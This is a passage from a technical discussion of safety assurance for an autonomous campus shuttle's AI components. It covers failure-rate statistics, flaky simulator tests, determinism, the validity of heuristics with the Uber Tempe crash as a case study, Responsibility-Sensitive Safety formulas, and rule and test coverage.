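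Conditions can also change after the test. Students may start riding electric scooters, or a new building may cast shadows across the route. The detector stays the same, but it now faces different demands, so the old estimate of p no longer applies. According to Adelard, even an update to another component can have this effect. A new camera that renders colours differently is one example.

Given these objections, Adelard's conclusion holds only in a limited form. A failure rate is meaningful for a frozen model in stated conditions, if the test demands represent those conditions and the team has allowed for correlation between the demands.

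### Estimating performance by situation

A single rate also treats all demands as if they were equally difficult. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night or fog at dawn. Engineers divide the ODD into situations and count the component's successes s and failures f in each. With the method's standard settings, the estimated success probability and the uncertainty are

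estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (s + f + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed success rate and the uncertainty approaches zero. If the vehicle's situation cannot be identified with certainty, the method divides each result between the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80 percent probability that it was raining when a failure occurred, the method counts 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

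The researchers tested the method on a neural network that finds people and other objects in road images. They used the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and counted each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
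| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A developer who saw only the overall figure would not suspect the poor result in fog. If the 22 trials in fog were independent, a detector that finds 65.3 percent of people would find five or fewer in only about one in 18,000 such sets of trials. But several people may appear in one image, so a few difficult images could account for much of the result. The finding justifies collecting more data in fog and keeping the shuttle out of fog until the team has that data.

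When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, weighting each by how often it occurred, the overall estimate was still 0.653. Its uncertainty was about 21 times as large but still small, at 0.0017. The separate estimates for each situation are more useful than the corrected overall estimate.

CUBICS assumes only that trials within a situation are alike, not that all trials are. Even this can be false. The researchers mention that failures may cluster among people in dark clothing at night, a group their categories do not separate out. Finer categories would help, but ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, and most would have hardly any data. The method also never discounts old results, so it reacts slowly if performance drifts. Its total leaves out any situation that nobody thought to define.

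### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the shuttle's developer wants to claim that p is below some limit, and plans a test in which the detector must handle n demands without a failure. If each demand fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing the whole test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants this chance to be no more than a small number α if p is at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

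n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05, and a limit of p = 0.0001 per demand requires 29,956 failure-free demands. When p is small, the formula gives approximately 3/p, which here is 30,000. The confidence level means that a detector with a failure probability of 0.0001 or worse would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a detector that passed has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit.

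A single failure ends this test. A team that decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 47,400 demands to support the same claim. It cannot extend the test to 47,400 after seeing a failure, because that would give a bad detector a second chance to pass.

For a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), so showing that the rate is below λ with confidence 1 − α takes −ln(α)/λ failure-free hours. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95 percent confidence, that is about 3 billion hours. A thousand shuttles driving day and night would need about 340 years. Herd and colleagues also consider it impractical to show by mileage alone that catastrophic events are rare.

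Even 30,000 demands take a lot of work if a person has to check each result, which Adelard expects will be necessary for most AI applications. Images from the same recording can't replace separate demands. If 30,000 images from 100 recordings amount to only 100 independent tests, passing all of them supports a failure probability of about 3 percent, not 0.01 percent.

### What run-to-run variation changes

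Run-to-run variation does not change these numbers if the demands are independent and come from real operation. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely kinds of demand. One detector is deterministic and fails only on one kind, every time. Another is non-deterministic and fails on 100 kinds, with probability 0.01 on each run. Both have the same chance of handling 30,000 random demands without failure, because both have p = 0.0001 and the formula doesn't depend on how much of the randomness comes from the choice of demand and how much from the run.

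The difference appears when a team repeats a fixed scenario, for example a simulated child who runs out from behind a van. If the shuttle and the simulator are deterministic, one run settles whether this version passes that exact scenario. If the shuttle hits the child in 5 percent of runs, it will pass a single run 95 percent of the time. The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once:

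ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The team therefore needs 59 runs. Ten runs would reveal the fault only 40 percent of the time.

This matters most after a repair. Suppose an engineer changes the braking rules and then runs the child scenario ten times without a collision. Even if the change had no effect, there was a 60 percent chance of this result.

### More scenarios or more repeats

A team with limited computer time has to choose between running new scenarios and repeating old ones. Suppose it wants to estimate the average gap that the shuttle leaves when it stops for a pedestrian. It draws n scenarios at random from those expected in operation and runs each m times. Let σs² be the variance between the scenarios' true averages, and σr² the typical variance between runs of one scenario. The average of m runs then has a variance of σs² + σr²/m, and averaging over n scenarios divides this by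 n:

variance of the mean = σs²/n + σr²/(nm)

If the total number of runs, nm, is fixed, the run-to-run term is fixed too, and only using more scenarios can reduce the standard error. With σs = 60 cm, σr = 30 cm and 300 runs, 300 scenarios run once each give a standard error of about 4 cm. Thirty scenarios run ten times each give about 11 cm, and repeating those thirty further would hardly reduce it.

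Repeats become worthwhile when scenarios are expensive to build. If preparing a scenario costs cs and running it once costs cr, the cheapest way to a given precision is to run each scenario about

m = √((cs/cr) × (σr²/σs²))

times. If a new scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the shuttle's figures give m = 5. Repeats are also necessary when the question concerns one scenario, as it does after a repair, and the team needs at least some of them to measure σr in the first place. The formula assumes a random choice of scenarios, whereas a team may also pick particular ones for coverage.

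### Inconsistent results in driving simulators

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though neither the test nor the software has changed. Experiments with driving simulators have found many such tests.

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured how much variation a simulator can produce without a neural network driving the car. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. They ran each of six tests 1,000 times and recorded positions ten times a second. In the worst case, after a car hit a pedestrian, the positions had a standard deviation of 59 cm. In the two tests with only pedestrians, the standard deviation was less than a billionth of a millimetre.

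Rare variation is easy to overlook. In a preliminary trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and the other three were off by about 10 cm. A team that stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74 percent chance of seeing no such deviation.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) tested five combinations of simulator and driving software in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They generated random tests for each combination, ran every test ten times and checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping away from other vehicles. The table gives the number of flaky tests for the least and most affected requirements.

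| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 40 to 163 |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate neural networks within a larger program) | 1,000 | 0 to 64 |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network from sensors to steering) | 100 | 0 to 40 |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 227 to 744 |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 9 |

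The last two rows involve the same simulator and driver, so flakiness depends heavily on what the test contains.

Amini and colleagues also compared running each random test once with running it ten times and keeping the worst result. With Pylot, running 1,000 tests once each found 19 failures to keep clear of other vehicles, and running each test ten times found 66. The repeats used ten times as much computing, though. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests run once each would have found about 190 failures, which supports choosing new scenarios over repeats when they are easy to generate. The study's figures for CARLA's built-in controller are hard to reconcile. For the same requirement, ten runs per test found 645 failures and single runs found none, yet only 66 of 1,000 tests had been flaky in the earlier measurement.

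Some researchers discard flaky tests, which give inconsistent results, and so risk discarding real failures. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports removing the 1 to 5 percent of tests that were flaky. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, in which the street vanished from under the car. The others showed unstable driving or small differences between plausible runs, such as a car hitting a bicycle in one run and just missing it in another.

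In a more recent experiment, reported in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. The number of safety violations differed between runs in 96 scenarios, or 43.6 percent. In one run of one scenario, another car cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe crash, while in another run it stayed behind and the collision was mild. Such a scenario counted as inconsistent even if every run contained a collision, so fewer than 43.6 percent may have switched between pass and fail. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, only three of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results, but the driving software and scenarios were also different.

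Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for the point at which two recordings of a scenario first differed. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, they differed within the first three observations that the simulator sent to the driving software, so the variation usually began in the simulator's start-up. The driving software may also vary, since differing inputs could hide its own variation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that tests of Baidu's Apollo driving system produced many failures that were not fully reproducible, and gives Apollo's own non-determinism as a main reason.

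These results make a test report hard to interpret unless it gives the number of runs. If a shuttle is run once through each of 1,000 simulated scenarios, some passes may be luck, and some failures may come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) tries to separate those failures from real ones by running each test in more than one simulator and searching for failures that occur in all of them. This at least doubles the computation and may miss a real failure that only one simulator models well.

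### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the random seed is the easiest remedy. It makes deliberate randomness repeatable, but does not control variation caused by timing or the order of additions. It can also make a test too narrow. If the shuttle's route planner uses a new seed on every trip, a test with one fixed seed covers only one of the many paths it might choose. The team should test with many seeds and record each one so that it can reproduce failures.

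Deterministic computation also removes variation from arithmetic and scheduling, but it is slower, as the measurements on language models showed. In CARLA, Chance and colleagues tried the game engine's settings for determinism and found no significant improvement. All six of their tests stayed within 1 cm only when they kept the computer's load at or below 75 percent and ignored everything after a collision. Leaving a quarter of the computer idle is acceptable, but ignoring what follows a collision is a more serious restriction, because the team may need to know whether the shuttle stops or drags the person along.

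Logging for replay lets outputs vary but records what engineers need to reproduce a particular run: the inputs, seeds, stored state, and the order and time of messages. The main drawback is the storage it needs. A colour camera recording ten uncompressed 1920 × 1080 images a second produces about 224 gigabytes an hour. The shuttle could keep only the last 30 seconds before a hard stop, which takes about 2 gigabytes per camera. Ordinary video compression would save more space, but it changes pixel values, so it could change a borderline detection. Replay is also of limited use after a repair, because if the new version brakes earlier, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have seen.

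Developers can also accept variation and limit it with a requirement on the output. They might require the shuttle to stop at least a metre from the child in at least 99.9 percent of runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend such tolerances or probabilistic checks when the randomness is intended. The limit must be justified on safety grounds. Chance and colleagues chose a tolerance of 1 cm because a tolerance of a metre could not distinguish a collision from a near miss, while an extremely small one would raise alarms over harmless rounding. Statistical requirements also take many runs to verify. For example, showing 99.9 percent compliance with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 runs without a violation.

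A team has to find out how much its results vary before it chooses a remedy. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. That is enough to show whether inconsistency is common, but not to rule out faults in a particular scenario, because ten runs would probably miss a fault that occurs 5 percent of the time.

### Should developers have to make components deterministic?

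The best argument for requiring determinism is that it makes faults reproducible. If the shuttle fails to brake in a test, engineers can run the same input again, watch the fault develop and check whether a change removes it. An accident investigator can do the same with a recording. A test that passed yesterday and fails today also points to a change in the software, whereas with a non-deterministic component the failure might be due to chance.

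Debugging is possible without determinism, but it takes more effort. A common method called delta debugging removes part of a failing test and runs it again. If the test still fails, the engineer keeps the shorter version and repeats the process until nothing more can be removed. When outputs vary, one run is not enough to show whether the removed part mattered. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method by trying removals quickly, confirming them with repeated runs only when necessary and undoing those that turn out to be wrong. The paper tests this approach on a lift control system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because shortening them also removed events that added irrelevant variation.

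Opponents of requiring determinism can reply that a deterministic component may repeat the same dangerous error. Suppose one detector misses a certain pedestrian in 30 percent of images, independently each time. The chance that it misses her in five successive images is about one in 400, so the tracking rules will probably register her. Suppose another detector always misses people in her kind of coat. It will miss her in all five images, and so will the detector in every other shuttle of the same model. Adelard similarly argues that spreading a task over many identical AI systems brings little benefit if one systematic fault can make them all fail.

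This reply shows that determinism is not evidence of safety, but it is a weak argument for letting outputs vary. The detector in the favourable example makes independent errors. Accidental variation from rounding does not make errors independent, because it changes whether the detector reports a person only when the score is already close to the threshold. If the detector gives the woman in the coat a score of 0.1, it will miss her in every run. A developer who wants errors to be less alike can add a different kind of sensor or feed the detector slightly shifted copies of each image. Both methods are compatible with determinism if the shuttle records its inputs and seeds.

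In a draft standard on checking AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) raises another objection, that consistent behaviour "is not always desirable" because environments change. The draft was still unpublished when it went back to its committee for further work in October 2025. The objection justifies updating a model when the campus changes, but not letting one version give two answers to the same image.

The shuttle's developer should therefore require the detector and the braking rules to reproduce their outputs from a recording. Both run on the shuttle's own computer, so the drawbacks should be modest. For a planner that searches until its time runs out, strict determinism could mean worse paths or slower responses, so a log and a firm limit on the planner's outputs may be better. A hospital that rents a language model may get neither determinism nor a complete log, and would then have to rely on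 repeated tests and on checks of each answer. None of these choices reduces the evidence needed to support a claimed failure rate. Even a perfectly repeatable detector must handle about 30,000 independent demands without failure before its developer can claim a failure probability below 0.0001.

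## Heuristics and the conditions under which they are valid

Even if the shuttle's braking rules reproduce every output when a recording is replayed, the shuttle can still brake too late, because some of the rules are heuristics, such as the half-second rule for dropping lost tracks. A heuristic is not guaranteed to work outside the conditions it assumes, so the developer must identify those conditions and check whether the campus meets them.

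### What separates a heuristic from other rules

A rule can be exact and still be a heuristic. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) cites a standard definition of an algorithm as a finite set of well-defined rules that solves a problem in a finite number of steps. The half-second rule is exact and finite, but nobody has shown that it solves the problem. A sorting program comes with a proof that it puts every list in order. A similar proof for the half-second rule would require that nothing on the campus ever hides a person for more than half a second.

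"Heuristic" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Many route planners use A*, a search method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore the routes that look shortest first. Programmers call this estimate a heuristic, but if it never exceeds the true distance, as the straight-line distance never does, A* provably finds the shortest route on its map.

A specification describes the required result, for example that the shuttle must not hit a person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The half-second rule is one way to achieve that result. A test may confirm that the software drops tracks after exactly half a second without showing that half a second is safe. A safety limit, such as the shuttle's top speed of 20 km/h, restricts what the shuttle may do regardless of the heuristics' output.

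### Four kinds of heuristic in AI components

Expert-system rules record what specialists know. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, contained hundreds of them. *Details of the Consultation System*, a description of MYCIN, includes a rule that if an unidentified organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A doctor can tell from the 0.8 that the rule is sometimes wrong, but not under which conditions it fails.

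Clancey (1993), who joined the project in 1975, recalls puzzling over why a rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under seven. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but a doctor who knows that this is the reason for the rule may still prescribe it to a child with a deadly infection that nothing else will treat. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) explains that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification, which a program containing only the rule cannot do.

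Search shortcuts reduce the number of options that a program examines. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a planner that works with instructions such as "overtake that car on your left" instead of exact positions. It inspects at most 10,000 paths at a time, however far ahead it plans. The shortcut is valid only if one of those paths is good enough. For example, the planner will not find a way past a fallen tree if the only way past is a manoeuvre that no instruction describes.

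Thresholds and delays, such as the half-second limit and the two-second rule for following another car, are common in tracking and control. At 90 km/h, the two-second rule gives a gap of 50 metres, whether the road is dry or icy. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that such fixed rules may improve safety on average but can be too cautious or too optimistic in a particular case.

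A trained model can also rely on patterns that work only in some conditions. The classifier that used snow as evidence for a bear gave good answers as long as the bears stood on snow and the dogs did not. Nobody chose that rule or wrote down its assumption, so it is debatable whether it counts as a heuristic.

The argument against counting a learned pattern as a heuristic is that engineers can inspect heuristics, whereas the pattern lies somewhere in millions of parameters. Ladkin similarly distinguishes trained networks from symbolic AI, such as hand-written rules, which standard verification mostly suits. He also cites research suggesting that some deep networks are underspecified, meaning that several different patterns fit their training data equally well. A team may therefore not know which pattern its detector uses.

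A learned pattern resembles a hand-written heuristic in the way that matters for safety, because its answers depend on conditions that may stop holding. Hand-written rules can also lack a written reason, as the tetracycline rule shows. Calling both heuristics is more helpful in a safety case, provided the team treats its list of a model's assumptions as guesses to test. If engineers suspect that the detector recognises people partly by the pavement under them, they can test it on photographs of people on grass. A good result removes that suspicion, but the detector may still depend on conditions that nobody has thought of.

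### Heuristics for judging the tests

All four kinds operate inside the product, but assessors use other heuristics to judge whether a team has tested it enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticise two of these. One is the number of miles driven, which counts a mile on an empty road the same as a mile in heavy traffic. The other is the number of disengagements, or times a safety driver had to take over. A low number may only mean that the roads were easy, and near misses may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult accidents.

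A bad braking heuristic can cause a collision directly, while a bad heuristic for judging tests can lead a company to release a vehicle with that braking heuristic. Better measures of test coverage can help the company judge its tests, but they do not make the braking heuristic valid.

### Validity as a claim in four parts

A safety case can state the validity of a heuristic as a claim with four parts, each of which needs its own evidence:

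1. The team has listed the heuristic's assumptions.
2. The assumptions hold throughout the ODD.
3. The system detects any violation in time to respond.
4. The heuristic's answer is still tolerable when an assumption fails.

If anyone could prove the second part, the last two would be unnecessary. Nobody can prove it on an open campus, so the team needs a way to detect exceptions and a tolerable result when detection fails.

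Suppose the shuttle predicts pedestrians' movements with the rule "a person on the road is at a crossing". It expects people to walk in front of it only at the crossings on its map, and does not slow down for anyone elsewhere. The rule is valid only if pedestrians use the crossings, the map contains every crossing, the shuttle knows its own position accurately enough to place a person on the map, and the detector recognises the person.

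The first of these assumptions is false on almost any campus, because students take short cuts, and a few hours of video would show where. Limiting the route to a fenced road might make the assumption true. The shuttle could detect violations by comparing each person's position with the map. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s², it needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so detecting a person 5 metres ahead would be too late. If the shuttle misses a violation, it keeps driving towards someone on the road, which is not tolerable. The developer should replace the rule with one that treats anyone on the road as likely to cross, and accept some unnecessary stops.

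### The collision in Tempe

A similar assumption contributed to the death in Tempe that preceded work on UL 4600. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

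Uber's system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its label. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians and measured their movement. Whenever a label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history.

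The table follows the NTSB's timeline and adds the assumption that failed at each step.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The first label is right |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | An unidentified object stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | A new label means a new object |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV | An object with this label follows its lane |
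| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Labels last long enough to build up a history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | A new label means a new object |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | A bicycle in a lane follows the lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | The object will stay put while the SUV steers around it |
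| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | There is time to wait, and the operator is watching |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Hard braking is pointless if it cannot prevent the collision |

The sensors tracked the woman for 4.4 seconds before the system recognised an emergency. Two positions are enough for a rough estimate of velocity, so the earlier positions the system discarded would have shown her crossing the road. The changing labels were also a sign that a condition of the heuristic had been violated. A car that slowed down whenever an object's label kept changing would have detected this without knowing what the object was.

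The NTSB gives two accounts of the crosswalk's role. In describing the crash data, it says that the system never labelled the victim a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. In its later analysis, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but never assigned them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The second account fits the software's design better. If it is right, a steady, correct label could still have saved her, because the system would have kept her tracking history.

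Uber had added the final delay, a one-second pause called action suppression, because it had found that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause began when avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the system checked the hazard, or the operator could take over, but no alarm sounded when the pause began. Afterwards the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

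Removing the pause alone would have helped little. Based on the speeds the NTSB reported, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the system limited the rate of change of deceleration to 5 m/s³, so deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the impact speed would still have been roughly 50 to 55 km/h. Uber later removed the pause, raised the limit to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe.

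Uber had good reason to know that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect this, and operators told investigators that they saw it routinely. Its test cars had driven this 18-kilometre route about 50,000 times, which would have impressed anyone who judged the testing by distance.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most.

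Some causes lay outside the heuristics. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds, although an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, which could have served as a backup. These causes still affect whether the one-second pause was valid, because it relied on an attentive operator.

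### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted rules whose safety they could prove. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns principles such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum following distance is

d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + a·ρ)² / (2·br) − vf² / (2·bf)

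or zero if the result is negative. Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at br or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than bf. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

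Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a be 0.3 g, br be 0.6 g and bf be 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Then

d = 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres

The proof covers the worst case that these values allow. If the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, once their speeds are equal the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps both above zero. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking after its response time. It then reaches either a safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap falls below d. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proved that no collision occurs.

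Koopman and colleagues found that the formula's original proof assumes the rear car has the weaker brakes, although the statement of the result does not mention this. If the rear car brakes at 1 g and the front car at only 0.3 g, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop sooner. But the rear car needs a gap of 1.4 metres to avoid hitting the front car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

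### Are the assumed values realistic?

The main objection to RSS is that nobody knows the right values for its parameters. A car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake, and Koopman and colleagues point out that better tyres or brakes can raise that limit. The rear car's own brakes may be wet, worn or hot. If they deliver only 0.5 g instead of 0.6 g, the required distance in the example rises from 40.5 to 52.4 metres, and a car that kept the shorter distance could crash despite the proof.

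Response times cause the same difficulty. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses a driver model, based on a UN regulation, that reacts in 0.35 seconds. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting method, uses 0.8 seconds on highways. With the other values unchanged, the shorter response time gives a distance of about 35 metres and the longer one about 53 metres.

Assuming the worst value every time would make the vehicle useless. The required distance would be 72.4 metres if the front car could stop instantly, and 695 metres if the rear car were on ice and could brake at only 0.05 g while the front car still had good grip. Koopman and colleagues also list events that violate the assumptions, such as a boulder stopping the front car or another car cutting in too close. However, *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, argues that RSS distances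 are often longer than physics requires.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof breaks if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They reply that regulators should set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. There is some precedent. Slides by IEEE (2022), an engineering standards body, cite a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume cars in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Such a rule helps settle who is responsible for a crash, which is what RSS was meant to do, but it does not stop a car in front from braking harder.

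IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that developers must consider, but as symbols rather than numbers. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing the numbers. This is difficult even for pedestrian speeds. The studies summarised in the slides report a top speed for pedestrians crossing against the rules of 4.6 m/s in one case and 12.4 m/s in another, and the higher figure is about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run.

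Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, such as dry, level road or icy hills, each with its own worst-case values. Engineers can then prove that a following distance is safe within each part. The vehicle may still misjudge which part it is in, but when in doubt it can assume a more hazardous one. This is the most convincing reply for the shuttle, because its developer can measure braking on every surface of a single mapped route, although the shuttle must still recognise a patch of wet leaves before its wheels reach it.

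Others let the values change continuously. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that no single set of values suits all conditions, and cites studies in which values matched to average drivers could be too weak in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. *SafeCast* estimates braking limits from the recent movements of surrounding traffic. This may produce smoother driving, but it weakens the guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes may still brake as hard as the car allows. Koopman and colleagues avoid putting statistical estimates into the formula for a similar reason.

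The formula depends on correct perception of the road, whatever values are chosen. According to IEEE's *WG*, the page of the group that wrote IEEE 2846, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For most of the last five seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software would have given RSS an object that was stationary in the next lane or moving along it, for which the correct response is to keep driving.

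## How much of the operating conditions heuristics and tests cover

The 50,000 or so trips that Uber's test cars had made along the Tempe route do not show what share of the possible situations the software could handle. Coverage is a ratio that expresses such a share:

coverage = items that the rules handle or the tests exercise / all items on a list

A coverage figure depends on the list of items to be covered as much as on the tests. In *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a coverage measure for neural networks, a handful of images executed every line of the networks' Python code but activated less than 34 percent of their neurons. Any image runs through much the same lines of code, so line coverage is almost useless for judging the tests. A team can also raise its coverage without running new tests, by removing untested items from the list.

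Four kinds of list are common, and each can leave out something different.

| Items on the list | Example for the shuttle | Source of the list | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Stop for a person within 10 metres" | The software | Situations for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Conditions | Rain at night | The description of the ODD | Factors nobody thought of |
| Scenarios | A child runs out from behind a parked van | Recordings, accident reports, engineers' experience | Events nobody recorded or imagined |
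| Internal states | One neuron's output above 0.5 | The trained model | Any connection with events on the campus |

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, so unlike a set of conditions, it develops over time. Rain, darkness and a parked van are conditions, but the danger to the child also depends on when she starts running and how far away the shuttle is. Both vary continuously, so nobody can list every version of the scenario. The review describes the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which gives some test scenarios in words and leaves the exact numbers to the testing body. Two testers can therefore use quite different tests to cover "pedestrian near the edge of the field of view".

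### Gaps, conflicts and unreachable rules

Developers of expert systems had to deal with coverage early because their programs contained hundreds of rules added over several years. In 1982, Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. It listed the possible combinations of conditions and reported those where no rule applied or where rules disagreed. A few years later, a team at Lockheed added checks on chains of rules, where one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition. These checks can find rules that will never apply.

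Suppose the shuttle has four rules for an object on the road ahead:

1. If a person is within 10 metres, stop.
2. If a person is farther away, slow to 10 km/h.
3. If a stationary object is within 10 metres, steer around it at walking pace.
4. If an unidentified object is farther away, keep going.

The rules use three conditions with two values each, which makes eight combinations.

| Label | Distance | Movement | Rules that apply | Action |
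|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Within 10 m | Moving | 1 | Stop |
| Person | Within 10 m | Stationary | 1 and 3 | **Conflict:** stop or steer around |
| Person | Farther away | Moving | 2 | Slow down |
| Person | Farther away | Stationary | 2 | Slow down |
| Unidentified | Within 10 m | Moving | None | **Gap** |
| Unidentified | Within 10 m | Stationary | 3 | Steer around |
| Unidentified | Farther away | Moving | 4 | Keep going |
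| Unidentified | Farther away | Stationary | 4 | Keep going |

Whoever wrote rule 3 was probably thinking of rubbish bins, not of someone standing in the road looking at a phone. If the software uses the first rule that applies, the shuttle will stop for this person, but only because rule 1 comes before rule 3. An engineer could change this by reordering the list, without editing any rule. The rules do not cover an unidentified object moving nearby. Such objects do occur, as when Uber's software repeatedly labelled the woman in Tempe "other" as she crossed the road.

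Four tests are enough to apply every rule once: a person walking 5 metres ahead, a person walking 20 metres ahead, a box lying 5 metres ahead and a box lying 20 metres ahead. They cover 100 percent of the rules but only 50 percent of the combinations, and they miss the gap and the conflict.

The quickest fix is to add a final rule, "otherwise, stop". This would fill every gap in any table, but it could also make the shuttle stop for drifting plastic bags and throw standing passengers forward, so the developer has to justify stopping like any other action.

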